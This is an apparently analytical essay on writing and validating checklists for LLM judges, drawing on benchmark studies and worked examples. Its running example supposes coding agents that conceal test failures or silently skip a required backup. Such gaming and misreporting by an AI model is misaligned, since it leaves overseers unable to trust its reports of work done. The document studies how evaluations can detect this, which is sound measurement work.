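G3 requires that the agent "ran tests and reported the failures". The table shows the judge's answers for three agents, both when the judge requires both parts and when it accepts either one.

| What the agent did | R3: ran the full suite | R4: reported every failure | G3, both parts required | G3, one part accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the suite and reported the failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
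| Ran the suite and concealed the failures | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ran no tests | No | No | No | No |

An agent that conceals failures gets the same answer as one that never ran the tests if G3 is read strictly, and the same answer as an honest agent if it is read loosely. Neither reading singles out concealed failures, which the company would particularly want to know about.

Splitting the item solves this, but the new items need careful wording. An agent that runs no tests finds no failures, so a literal judge could decide that it reported all of them and answer yes to R4. The item should state the correct answer when no tests ran. Similarly, an INCOSE rule says that writers should state when a condition applies instead of leaving readers to infer it.

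Researchers usually measure bundling by having people or models label the bundled items, although RIFT's annotators agreed less about this fault than about any other. Searching for joining words takes less work. INCOSE advises against "and", "or", "unless" and "as well as", among others, and a search for "and" would find G3. The same search would also flag harmless phrases such as "terms and conditions", and it would miss "the public interface is unchanged", which covers every function in the interface.

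Instead of splitting bundled items, a checklist can allow a third answer for items that are partly satisfied. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three AI research agents, using 101 research questions with 2,593 items, all written by people. Graders could mark each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, with half credit for partially satisfied items. Counting those items as failures lowered the agents' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points. Because they had earned half credit, partially satisfied items make up very roughly 12% to 16% of the total weight, although some of them may be vague rather than bundled.

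The third answer also made model judges' grades less consistent with people's. Sharma and colleagues measured this using macro F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer and treats the people's answers as correct. It was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two answers, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. Some of that drop is expected, because random answers score about a half with two options and about a third with three. "Partially satisfied" also doesn't record which part is missing, so the company still wouldn't know whether the agent had skipped the tests or concealed the failures.

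### Vague items

A search for vague words doesn't work well on the payments example. INCOSE's list of adjectives to avoid includes "adequate", "appropriate" and "reasonable", but not "clean" (G5) or "robust" (G8). Other rules discourage certain uses of "before", "every" and "not", and a simple search for those words would flag R2, R4 and R6, three of the engineer's better items.

To find vague items, most researchers look for disagreement between judges, because competent judges with the same evidence should give the same answer if an item has only one reasonable reading. Lee and colleagues relied on this idea when they tested CheckEval.

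The most detailed example concerns a checklist that people wrote. GRoLTS, published in 2017, has 21 yes/no items for reviewing articles on studies that follow people over time and sort them into groups with similar patterns of change. One item is whether the article names the software. van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, had five models apply GRoLTS to 38 articles about post-traumatic stress disorder and compared the answers with those of human experts. Nearly every answer matched on some items, but only about 10% matched on the worst.

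Many of the disagreements were about item 15, which asks whether an article gives the number of people in each group for every statistical model it tested. These articles usually fit several models and then choose one. The language models often found the numbers for one or two and answered yes, whereas the experts answered no unless the article gave them all. Van der Kuil and colleagues split the item into one about the final statistical model and one about all the statistical models. They also made other items more specific. Item 6 asked for "information about the distribution of the observed variables", and the language models accepted basic descriptive statistics where the experts wanted a test, so the revised item names some suitable tests.

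The revised checklist has 19 items. On the same articles, agreement among the five models and the human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. The table compares each model's answers with the expert's. The rank correlation measures how closely the model's and the expert's total scores agree on the order of the articles.

| Model | Kappa, original | Kappa, revised | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, revised |
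|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Every model agreed more with the experts on individual items after the revision. Four of the five also ranked the articles better, but GPT-5 mini, which had the highest agreement, ranked them worse. With only 38 articles, this could be chance, but it's a reason not to assume clearer items always produce better scores.

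Agreement rose partly because of better wording, but also because Van der Kuil and colleagues dropped four troublesome items, including the worst one. If 21 items have an average accuracy of 70%, removing one with an accuracy of 10% raises the average to 73% without making anything clearer. The experts didn't grade the articles again. Instead, the researchers carried the old answers over to the new items where they could, but an old "no" on item 15 doesn't show whether the article gave the numbers for its final model. Agreement was also about 0.60 on articles about two other topics, but there are no figures for the original checklist on those topics, so these results can't show an improvement.

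GRoLTS shows that experts write vague items too, and that comparing people's answers with models' can find them. It does not show how often models write vague items.

### Does adding detail make an item clearer?

In *ResearchRubrics*, human writers made the items more specific. In one illustration, an item about the effects of social media first reads "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The second version requires "a few key areas", and the final one requires at least five domains, with examples such as mental health and politics. Two judges can now count the domains and get the same answer. But the final item is also stricter, so a response that covers four domains very well will fail it.

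Sharma and colleagues tested two ways of adding detail to items. Short examples in brackets raised agreement between judges and people by 1.2 to 3.6 points. For responses from Gemini's research agent, for instance, macro F1 rose from 0.733 to 0.760. Having a language model rewrite each item with extra qualifiers and examples lowered agreement on the same responses from 0.760 to 0.564. Agreement fell by about as much for the other two agents, to 0.508 and 0.528. These scores are barely better than random answers would get.

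Sharma and colleagues suggest that the longer items drifted from their original meaning and changed the emphasis. This is plausible, but the people probably graded against the original items and the judges against the rewritten ones. If so, the fall shows that the rewriting changed what the items required. It doesn't show that the new versions were vague, because two judges reading the same rewritten item might still agree. Either way, it's risky to have a model "clarify" an expert's items without checking that they still mean the same thing.

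### Why agreement doesn't show that an item is right

Judges can agree on an item that shouldn't be on the list. They can easily tell whether the agent added a changelog entry (G6), so they will almost always agree on that item, although the company never asked for one. Agreement would be just as high on the over-strict item about the dependency file (G2). Someone who revised a checklist only by removing the items that judges disagree about would keep the invented items and lose some important but difficult requirements.

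Judges can also agree on the wrong answer. For item 18 of GRoLTS, judges check whether the article includes plots for each model it tested. The language models' answers matched the experts' only about 10% of the time. Since the only answers are yes and no, any two language models must have given the same wrong answer in at least about 80% of cases. A researcher who looked only at agreement between the language models would have considered this one of the clearer items.

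Fleiss' kappa can hide disagreement between models and people when most of the graders are models. Five models and one person form 15 pairs, 10 of which contain only models. If all five models answer yes and the person answers no, two thirds of the pairs still agree.

Item 18 may not even be vague. The words "for each model" are fairly plain, and the experts followed them, so the language models may have stopped looking after they found one plot. Disagreement can result from a vague item or from careless judging, and somebody has to read the judges' explanations to tell which. Van der Kuil and colleagues learned from the explanations that the models were accepting partial reporting.

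### Unverifiable items

A judge may be unable to settle an item because nobody recorded the fact, or because the judge didn't get the record. For example, a judge can't settle the backup in R2 from the final code alone. If the system kept a log of the agent's commands, the company can give it to the judge. If the system kept no log and the backup file is gone, no judge could answer, and the company can only arrange to keep a log next time.

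These cases are easy to confuse when the judge may only answer yes or no. In the GRoLTS study, a search program picked the ten passages it ranked most relevant to each item, each about 1,000 words long. The judges saw only those passages and were prompted to answer no if the information was missing or unclear. A short article would fit into ten passages, but with a longer one, a "no" could mean either that the article never gave the information or that the program had picked the wrong passages.

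The same prompt had the opposite effect for material outside the article, because the judge had to treat any supplement or web address mentioned in the article as valid and available. An article could therefore get a yes for analysis code promised in an appendix, even if the appendix was empty. For the payments upgrade, this would be like accepting the agent's statement that it had made a backup.

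When the judge lacks evidence for R2, neither default answer works. A careful agent and a careless one both fail the item if the default is no and both pass if it is yes, so the item no longer distinguishes between them, which was the reason for including it.

A better measure would let the judge answer "can't tell" and then have it grade those items again with everything the system recorded. If the judge can then settle an item, it was unverifiable only because the judge hadn't been shown enough evidence. For the rest, either nobody recorded the fact or the item is too vague for any evidence to settle. G7, on whether customers noticed any downtime, might need a third round after the company has used the new version for a few weeks, because the evidence may not exist before then.

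INCOSE's engineering definition of "verifiable" is less demanding in one respect, because it depends on how the requirement is worded. Engineers can plan a test in advance and run it on the finished product. R2 would qualify, since someone could check that a backup exists and is older than the upgrade. A judge grading a finished run has only the evidence it is given, so the same item can be verifiable in one study and unverifiable in another. A count of unverifiable items therefore means little unless the study also describes what the judge saw. Checklist writers can note beside each item what evidence would show whether it was met, as the *CM2* checklists do.

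## Is an expert's checklist a sound yardstick?

An expert's checklist is better evidence of what a task requires than of what it doesn't. Experts who review each other's lists accept most of the items, so a generated list that lacks one of them has probably missed a real requirement. But a generated item that isn't on the expert's list may be a requirement the expert forgot. Recall is therefore more trustworthy than precision, although both are calculated as if the expert's list were complete and correct.

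### How far do two experts agree?

The most direct test is to have two experts independently write lists for the same task, then count the requirements they share. Suppose expert A lists 12 requirements, expert B lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. If we graded B's list against A's as we would a model's, it would have a recall of 8/12 (67%), a precision of 8/10 (80%) and an F1 of 0.73. A generated list with those scores would be as close to A's list as another expert's is, so it would be unreasonable to expect much higher scores from a model.

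There appears to be no published figure for this overlap, but one could be calculated from the two annotators' unmerged lists for *RubricBench*. The merged lists kept only items with consensus. Applying that rule strictly to A and B would leave only the 8 shared items, whereas keeping every item would leave 14. A generated list with one item for each of the 14 would have a precision of 57% against the shorter reference and 100% against the longer one.

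The closest published figure comes from *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial tasks. After one expert had written a list, an independent expert marked each item "agree" or "disagree", and the experts agreed on validity 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the listed items belong on the lists, but not that the lists are complete, because the second expert judged the existing items and did not write a new list. People also tend to accept a sensible item that they would not have thought of themselves.

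Some expert lists aren't independent of models. For *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted each list from the prompt and an expert's reference answer. Experts then developed the draft, and at least one other expert reviewed the result. If the draft omitted a requirement and the experts didn't notice, another model prone to the same omission could repeat it and still have perfect recall against the final list.

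### When people's lists and people's scores conflict

A sound checklist should also help a judge score work as people do. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways: with a plain prompt, a prompt that also mentioned likely answers, half as many items, one and a half times as many items, a round of self-criticism, and TICK's prompt without its examples. Eight judges, GPT-4o and seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, used the checklists to compare 885 pairs of responses and to rate 250 responses from 1 to 5. The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a judge had been inconsistent without one. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist-writing method for the pairs, and in none for the ratings.

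The researchers then looked for items that made a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, agree less with people's scores. They took the lists that had clearly lowered its agreement with people, removed one item at a time, and had it grade again. They called an item negative if removing it improved agreement. About 41% of the items in these lists were negative. The researchers read the 204 with the largest effects and found 177 (87%) perfectly usable. Of those, 77% overlapped with items that people had written.

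A hand count for InFoBench, which has human-written lists, is odder still. Of the 102 negative items, 75 (74%) had a human-written counterpart, compared with 29 of the 56 items that had improved agreement (52%). (The six methods often produce nearly identical items, so these counts represent fewer independent cases than they seem to.)

Furuhashi and colleagues suspect, with some reason, that the human scores are unreliable. Three specialists rated each InFoBench response, and their ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. But the small judge may also have answered some good items wrongly. Chance probably contributed too, because the researchers selected lists with extreme results, and grading again after any change tends to give a less extreme result. That would explain why, for the InFoBench lists that had helped, removing any of their 56 items made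 agreement worse. The study therefore shows that agreement with people's overall scores is a poor way to decide which items belong on a list, but it doesn't show that the human-written items are bad.

The same hand count suggests that the human-written lists were incomplete. Of 158 generated items, 54 had no human-written counterpart. Many of these covered things that mattered for judging the response but weren't stated in the instruction. The items that only people had written were more often about the format of the output.

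### A blind choice between expert and generated lists

To test FinAutoRubric without assuming that the experts were right, Lee and colleagues gave three in-house analysts the same 45 financial questions, each with an expert list and a generated list, and asked which list they would rather grade with. The lists were not labelled by source, and the analysts saw no reference answers. The table shows the counts for their 135 choices.

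| Benchmark | Chose the generated list | Tie | Chose the expert list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 107 | 7 | 21 |

The FrontierFinance row is the most interesting because FinAutoRubric had agreed least with the experts there. The rank correlation between response rankings based on its lists and those based on the experts' lists was 0.51 on FrontierFinance, 0.62 on BigFinanceBench and 0.68 on Finance Agent Benchmark. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to items in FrontierFinance's expert lists that require facts the question didn't ask for. All three analysts complained about such items in the list for a question on the number of employees at US Steel. A generator that kept to the question would score low on agreement with the expert lists even if its own lists were better.

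Three of the 45 expert lists also contained factual errors. The list for Shake Shack, a restaurant chain, included changes in head-office and pre-opening costs in a measure of profit that excludes both. The list for Intel included a fall in revenue for two divisions where revenue had grown. The list for Tesla apparently gave a third-quarter sales figure in place of the fourth-quarter one, an error found only when an analyst noticed it during the test. A judge that applied these items faithfully would have penalized correct answers. One analyst chose the expert list for Shake Shack without commenting on its figures, so a second expert's approval doesn't guarantee that an item is right.

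One weakness of the test is that the analysts worked in-house for the team whose method they were judging. Another is that the generated lists divided 100 points in steps of 0.1, while the expert lists used whole points, so anyone who knew FinAutoRubric's format could have recognized its lists. The analysts also disagreed about what should earn points. One objected to points for inputs and intermediate calculations, while another wanted credit for every step so that a grader could see where a mistake had happened. All three made the same choice on 23 questions, always for the generated list, but their overall agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.03). Kappa tends to be low when one answer is this common, and another measure, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.60.

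### Estimating the requirements that nobody listed

Experts A and B found 14 requirements between them, but there may be more. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The smaller the share of marked animals in the second batch, the larger the estimated population. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors had missed. For checklists, each expert's list counts as a catch, and a requirement on both lists counts as a marked animal caught again.

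Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the simplest estimate. Let $N$ be the unknown total, and suppose that A lists any given requirement with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$. On average, A then lists $Np_A$ requirements, B lists $Np_B$, and $Np_Ap_B$ are on both lists. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $N$, so with list lengths $n_A$ and $n_B$ and $m$ shared requirements,

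$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15$$

B found two thirds of A's requirements, so B presumably found two thirds of all requirements. Since B found 10, the estimated total is 15. A and B found 14 together, so the estimate is that they missed one.

The calculation depends on five assumptions:

- Both experts are looking for the same fixed set of requirements.
- They work independently.
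- Each expert is equally likely to think of any requirement.
- The matching correctly identifies the shared requirements.
- Every listed item is a real requirement.

Matching errors can change the estimate a great deal. If a strict rule matched only 5 of the 8 shared requirements, the estimate would rise from 15 to 24. Invented items also inflate it. If A had made up the 4 items that B lacks, removing them would leave A with 8 requirements and lower the estimate from 15 to 10.

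Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. Suppose a task has 10 obvious requirements, which each of two experts has a 0.9 probability of listing, and 10 obscure ones, for which the probability is 0.2. On average, each expert lists 11 requirements and 8.5 are on both lists, so the estimated total is about 14. Together the experts find 13.5, so they appear to have missed less than one requirement when they have actually missed 6.5 of the 20.

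Two similar models can make this worse, because their lists aren't independent. Suppose both models' lists for the payments upgrade cover the library version, the tests, the failure report and the public interface (R1, R3, R4 and R5), but omit the backup (R2) and the statement of undone steps (R6). The formula assumes independence, so it gives an estimate of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which wrongly suggests that nothing is missing. Two experts with the same training could have this problem too. Experts with different specialties, such as a security engineer and a database engineer, may have the reverse problem, because their lists will share few items and the estimate will be too high.

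Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) face a similar limit in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They collect useful prompt fragments from the web, a model's suggestions and an automatic prompt optimizer, then use capture-recapture to estimate how many remain. They note that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only fragments their sampling process could have found. The same reasoning applies to checklists from different models, though nobody seems to have measured how many omissions they share.

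Tests on software documents also found that the estimates are usually too low. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2001) used requirements documents inspected by professionals at NASA. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors, and the researchers calculated estimates for every possible group of two or more inspectors. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and the underestimates could be substantial. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also attribute underestimates to unmet assumptions. Briand, El Emam and Freimut point out that even the best method occasionally gave very inaccurate estimates.

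The 2001 study recommends the jackknife, a method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. For two lists, its simplest form takes the total found and adds half the number of requirements that only one expert found. A alone found 4 and B alone found 2, so the estimate is 14 + 3 = 17. The formula that Spangher and colleagues use gives 15.7. With only two lists, the experts could have missed one requirement or three, and the true number could be higher.

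### Best available standard, or one fallible sample?

Zhang and colleagues treat the expert list as the standard. Their best argument is that judges using the expert lists agreed with people's preferences far more often. A comparison also needs some reference, and if researchers used another model's list instead of the expert's, they would only learn whether the two models agree.

On the other view, an expert list contains only a sample of the reasonable requirements, and some of its items are wrong. RIFT's annotators found criteria missing from nearly half of the human-written lists they read, and Skalnes and colleagues found more redundancy in the physicians' lists than in the models'. Experts can also misjudge an item's weight. In the blind test, one analyst complained that an answer could stop halfway and still earn half the points on an expert list.

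These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different measures. The *RubricBench* result shows that the expert items cover much of what people care about when they choose between two responses, which a short list of essentials can do without being complete. So it is reasonable to count a missing expert item against a generated list, at least when a second expert has checked the item, but not to count every additional item as an error.

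### Pooling the lists

A better reference would combine lists from several experts and several unrelated models. Researchers would remove the writers' names and merge items that state the same requirement. Experts who wrote none of the lists would then decide whether the task requires each item. The accepted items would form the reference, and researchers would grade every list against it, including the experts' lists.

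Suppose a model writes 16 different items for the task that A and B worked on. Eight match A's list, and one matches only B's. The adjudicators reject one of A's items, which neither B nor the model had, and accept 3 of the model's 7 unmatched items. The pool then has 13 requirements from the experts and 3 new ones.

| List | Recall against A | Precision against A | Recall against pool | Precision against pool |
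|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | | | 11/16 (69%) | 11/12 (92%) |
| Expert B | 8/12 (67%) | 8/10 (80%) | 10/16 (63%) | 10/10 (100%) |
| Model | 8/12 (67%) | 8/16 (50%) | 12/16 (75%) | 12/16 (75%) |

The model covers more of the pool than either expert does, but it also adds four items that the task doesn't require. Comparing its checklist with A's list alone can't distinguish its three good additions from these four bad ones. Capture-recapture also underestimates the number of requirements. Without the rejected item, the experts' lists give an estimate of 11 × 10 / 8, or about 14, but the pool already contains 16.

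Pooling takes a lot of expert time. The five generators in *RubricBench* together write about 54 items per instruction, so a sample of 50 instructions would produce about 2,700 items before merging. At one minute per item, one adjudicator would need 45 hours. Experts would also have to adjudicate the new items from any generator tested later. Otherwise, the study would count a valid requirement as an error if no earlier list contained it.

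Adjudicators may also accept anything that sounds sensible, so researchers should plant some bad items among the real ones. Aich and colleagues do something similar with a simulated panel of five expert personas. Each persona proposes objectives for a task, these are merged into one list, and each persona then rates how well every checklist item fits every objective. The panel also rates planted items, such as generic statements about quality and items from a neighbouring field, and a good checklist should score clearly higher than these. If one model plays all five experts, they will probably share its blind spots.

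A cheaper design uses the expert's list to measure recall but judges precision separately. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, a generated item counts towards recall only if it matches a reference item, while precision depends on whether the item is judged useful. A valid requirement that the expert forgot therefore need not count as an error. The design's weakness is the definition of "useful". The full prompt for that judgment no longer exists, so other researchers can't check how strict it was.

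## How much do checklist errors change the verdict?

On hard comparisons, errors in the checklist change at least a fifth of the verdicts. In *RubricBench*, seven judges picked the better of two responses 22 to 28 percentage points more often with expert checklists than with generated ones. The difference is probably smaller on ordinary comparisons, but even there, judges in another study did worse with a checklist written from the instruction alone than with no checklist.

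### Changing only the checklist

Zhang and colleagues tested seven judges, including DeepSeek-v3.2, under three conditions: with no checklist, with the judge's own checklists, and with the experts' checklists. Guessing on the 1,147 pairs would score 50%.

| Judge | No checklist | Its own checklist | Expert checklist | Expert minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
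| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Most of these judges gained little from writing a checklist first, between 1.6 and 6.5 points, though DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19. The smallest gain, for Gemini-3-Flash, amounts to about 18 pairs and could be due to chance. Expert checklists helped every judge a great deal, and their advantage over the judges' own checklists was about as large for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

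The size of the gap depends on the kind of task. These are the results for DeepSeek-v3.2, which wrote its own checklists with the OpenRubric prompt.

| Kind of task | No checklist | Its own checklist | Expert checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 32.3% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| General chat | 26.5% | 61.3% | 79.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 56.0% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
| Coding | 46.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
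| Safety | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

The gap is only 8 points for instruction following, where the user states most of the requirements, but 64 points for safety. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose the right response in 33.8% of the safety pairs without a checklist and 31.3% with its own. There are only about 80 safety pairs, so that drop is two pairs and means nothing by itself. But the model was already wrong in about two thirds of the pairs without a checklist. It presumably judged responses by whether they did what the user asked, and then wrote that standard into its checklist. A model's own checklist is unlikely to correct a mistake that the model already makes as a judge.

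Zhang and colleagues also had two people judge 100 of the pairs, keeping to the checklist they were given. Readers can therefore compare the effect of changing the checklist with that of changing the judge.

| Judge | Expert checklist | Checklist by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People did 31 points worse with Gemini's checklist than with the expert one, and Gemini did 29 points worse. Gemini did 9 points worse than people with the expert checklist and 7 points worse with its own. With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the differences between people and Gemini are uncertain, but the effect of the checklist is much too large to be chance.

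### Two reversed verdicts

Some generated checklists led the judge to choose the worse response because they required the wrong behavior. For the impossible SQL converter, the generated checklist favored code presented as handling every case over a response that explained why this wasn't feasible and proposed code for a limited set of queries.

The verdict on the savings question was reversed in the same way, in favor of the response that guessed the missing interest rate.

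These errors are worse than random ones. A checklist unrelated to quality would still lead to the right choice between two responses about half the time, but one that requires an answer when the right response is a question will lead to the wrong choice nearly every time an answer is compared with a question.

### More generated items didn't help

Repeatedly refining the generated checklists helped no more than sampling extra ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, refinement changed GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%. Sampling 32 checklists instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%.

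Adding expert items helped. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two expert items chosen at random and 85.3% with up to eight. GPT-4o-mini rose from 64.5% to 72.7%.

Gemini-3-Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two expert items, but only 58.0% of the time with a complete generated checklist. Yet two items from an expert list of five give a recall of 40%, which is lower than the 47.5% recall of OpenRubric's lists. The number of omitted requirements therefore can't explain the whole gap.

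There are two likely explanations. First, an OpenRubric list has about 15 items, most of which match nothing on the expert list, so the useful items may have little influence on the verdict. Second, the omissions aren't random. Two expert items drawn at random will sometimes include the requirement that separates the two responses, such as a duty to refuse, but a model may leave it out every time. Deleting the unmatched items from the generated lists and grading again would help tell these explanations apart.

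### Would the gap be as large in ordinary use?

The results probably don't generalize to typical response pairs, because of how Zhang and colleagues chose theirs. They took pairs from existing collections and kept those that met at least one of three conditions: the instruction was complex, the worse response looked better on the surface, or judge models made at least two reasoning errors. The first condition favors instructions with implied requirements, which generated checklists often omit, and the last selects pairs that models already find hard to judge.

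This selection explains why some judges scored well below 50% without a checklist.

The benchmark's own annotators wrote the expert checklists, but the preferences came from the earlier collections. Nobody has reported whether checklists written by an independent group of experts for the same instructions would work as well.

Some verdicts were wrong even with the expert checklist. In one case, the user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The checklist required this, but neither response used a real quarterback, and the judge chose the response that satisfied more of the other items. In another case, both responses satisfied every item, so the judge made up an extra criterion to break the tie.

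### When a checklist is worse than none

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested generated checklists on pairs that hadn't gone through *RubricBench*'s filter. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE's 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses. Some of the pairs in *RubricBench* also come from PPE. The same model wrote the checklists and judged the responses.

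| Checklist | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the instruction alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| From the instruction and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

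A checklist written from the instruction alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four tests. This seems to contradict *RubricBench*, where generated checklists helped every judge at least slightly. The choice of pairs may explain part of the difference. On pairs selected to mislead a judge, any list that draws its attention back to the task is likely to help. A judge's unaided opinion is more accurate on ordinary pairs, so replacing it with a mediocre list can lower accuracy more.

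The scoring also differs. In *RubricBench*, the judge reads the checklist and both responses before choosing, so it can still use its own judgment. Shen and colleagues grade each item separately and add up the results. A response wins only if its total is higher, so two responses that satisfy the same number of items tie. If a tie counts as a wrong verdict, a list of easy items can push accuracy below 50% without favoring the worse response. That could explain the 42.9%, since both responses in each JudgeBench pair came from GPT-4o and were probably similar.

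### Splitting items until they separate the responses

The refined checklists in the table come from a procedure that Shen and colleagues call recursive rubric decomposition. A model reads the instruction and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes an initial checklist. If more than two of the eight responses satisfy an item, the model splits it into narrower items. The reasoning is that an item most responses pass is too broad to tell them apart.

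One filter then discards any item that favors a response by a weak model, Llama3-8B, over one by GPT-4o. A second discards items that largely repeat existing ones. The process ends after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average checklist grew from 7.4 items to about 20.

The mathematics behind the procedure shows why adding items has diminishing returns. Suppose a checklist has $m$ equally weighted items, each of which leans towards the better response by an amount $\mu$, with random error of variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors of any two items have a correlation of $\rho$, then

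$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

The quantity $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ works as an effective number of items. If $\rho$ is 0.2, 7 items count as 3.2 independent ones, 20 count as 4.2, and no checklist counts as more than 5. If the items are exact duplicates, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective number is always 1. Shen and colleagues therefore give less weight to items whose answers tend to move together.

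The formula also assumes that $\mu$ is positive, meaning that every item favors the better response at least slightly. An item that requires a calculation when the response should ask the user a question has a negative $\mu$. Adding such items increases the chance of a wrong verdict, and giving them more weight can too.

Refinement raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%, 17.7 points higher than with no checklist, but much of this gain depended on which models wrote the sample responses. Accuracy was 62.3% when GPT-4o wrote all of them. When GPT-4o and a small Llama model wrote them, it was 60.3%, and with equal weights it was 54.3%, slightly below the result with no checklist.

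Shen and colleagues suggest that responses from a different strong model bring a wider range of perspectives. A simpler possibility, for questions of knowledge and mathematics, is that Gemini's responses contained the right answer and GPT-4o included it in the checklist.

The filter that uses a weak model will wrongly discard an item that requires refusal if GPT-4o complies with a harmful request and Llama3-8B refuses. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal for some tasks, and recommend turning off or replacing the filter for those.

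Errors in verdicts can carry over into training. Shen and colleagues trained two small models with several kinds of checklist and tested them on BiGGen Bench, a general benchmark. Training with unrefined checklists based on sample responses hardly changed the overall scores but lowered the safety score from 75.9% to 71.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 70.1% to 61.0% for Llama 3.1-8B. With refined and reweighted checklists, the safety scores were 79.5% and 70.9%.

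### Comparing the scores from two checklists

Preferences between pairs aren't always available. Researchers can instead grade the same set of outputs with the expert checklist and the generated one, and then check whether the scores put the outputs in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ outputs without ties, if $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of output $i$,

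$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With eight outputs, swapping two neighbours in one of two identical orders lowers it to 0.98, while swapping the best and the worst lowers it to −0.17.

The correlation depends heavily on which outputs the researchers include. Take three agents working on the payments upgrade. One does everything, one upgrades the library but runs no tests, and one achieves almost nothing. Both checklists rank them in that order, so the correlation is 1.

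Suppose the same checklists are used to score three other agents, all of which satisfy the whole generated checklist. One makes the backup (R2), one skips it and admits this, and one skips it without saying so. Their expert scores are 6/6, 5/6 and 4/6, but their generated scores are equal, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is undefined.

In their study of HealthBench, Skalnes and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each medical conversation, using responses from eight models, and then averaged the results. They left out any conversation in which one of the checklists gave all eight responses the same score, because there is then no ranking to compare. But this rule also removes conversations in which the generated checklist fails to distinguish between any of the responses, so the average overstates how well that checklist performs.

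Changing the set of models changed the correlations, but the order of the three checklist generators stayed fairly stable. None of the differences between generators was statistically significant. The estimated advantage of Opus-5 over Qwen3.8-27B was 0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.15.

Another approach is to take one response per conversation, such as the physician's own, and correlate the two checklists' scores across conversations. This can confuse the quality of a checklist with the difficulty of the question, because both checklists will tend to give low scores on questions that are hard to answer well, even if they test different things.

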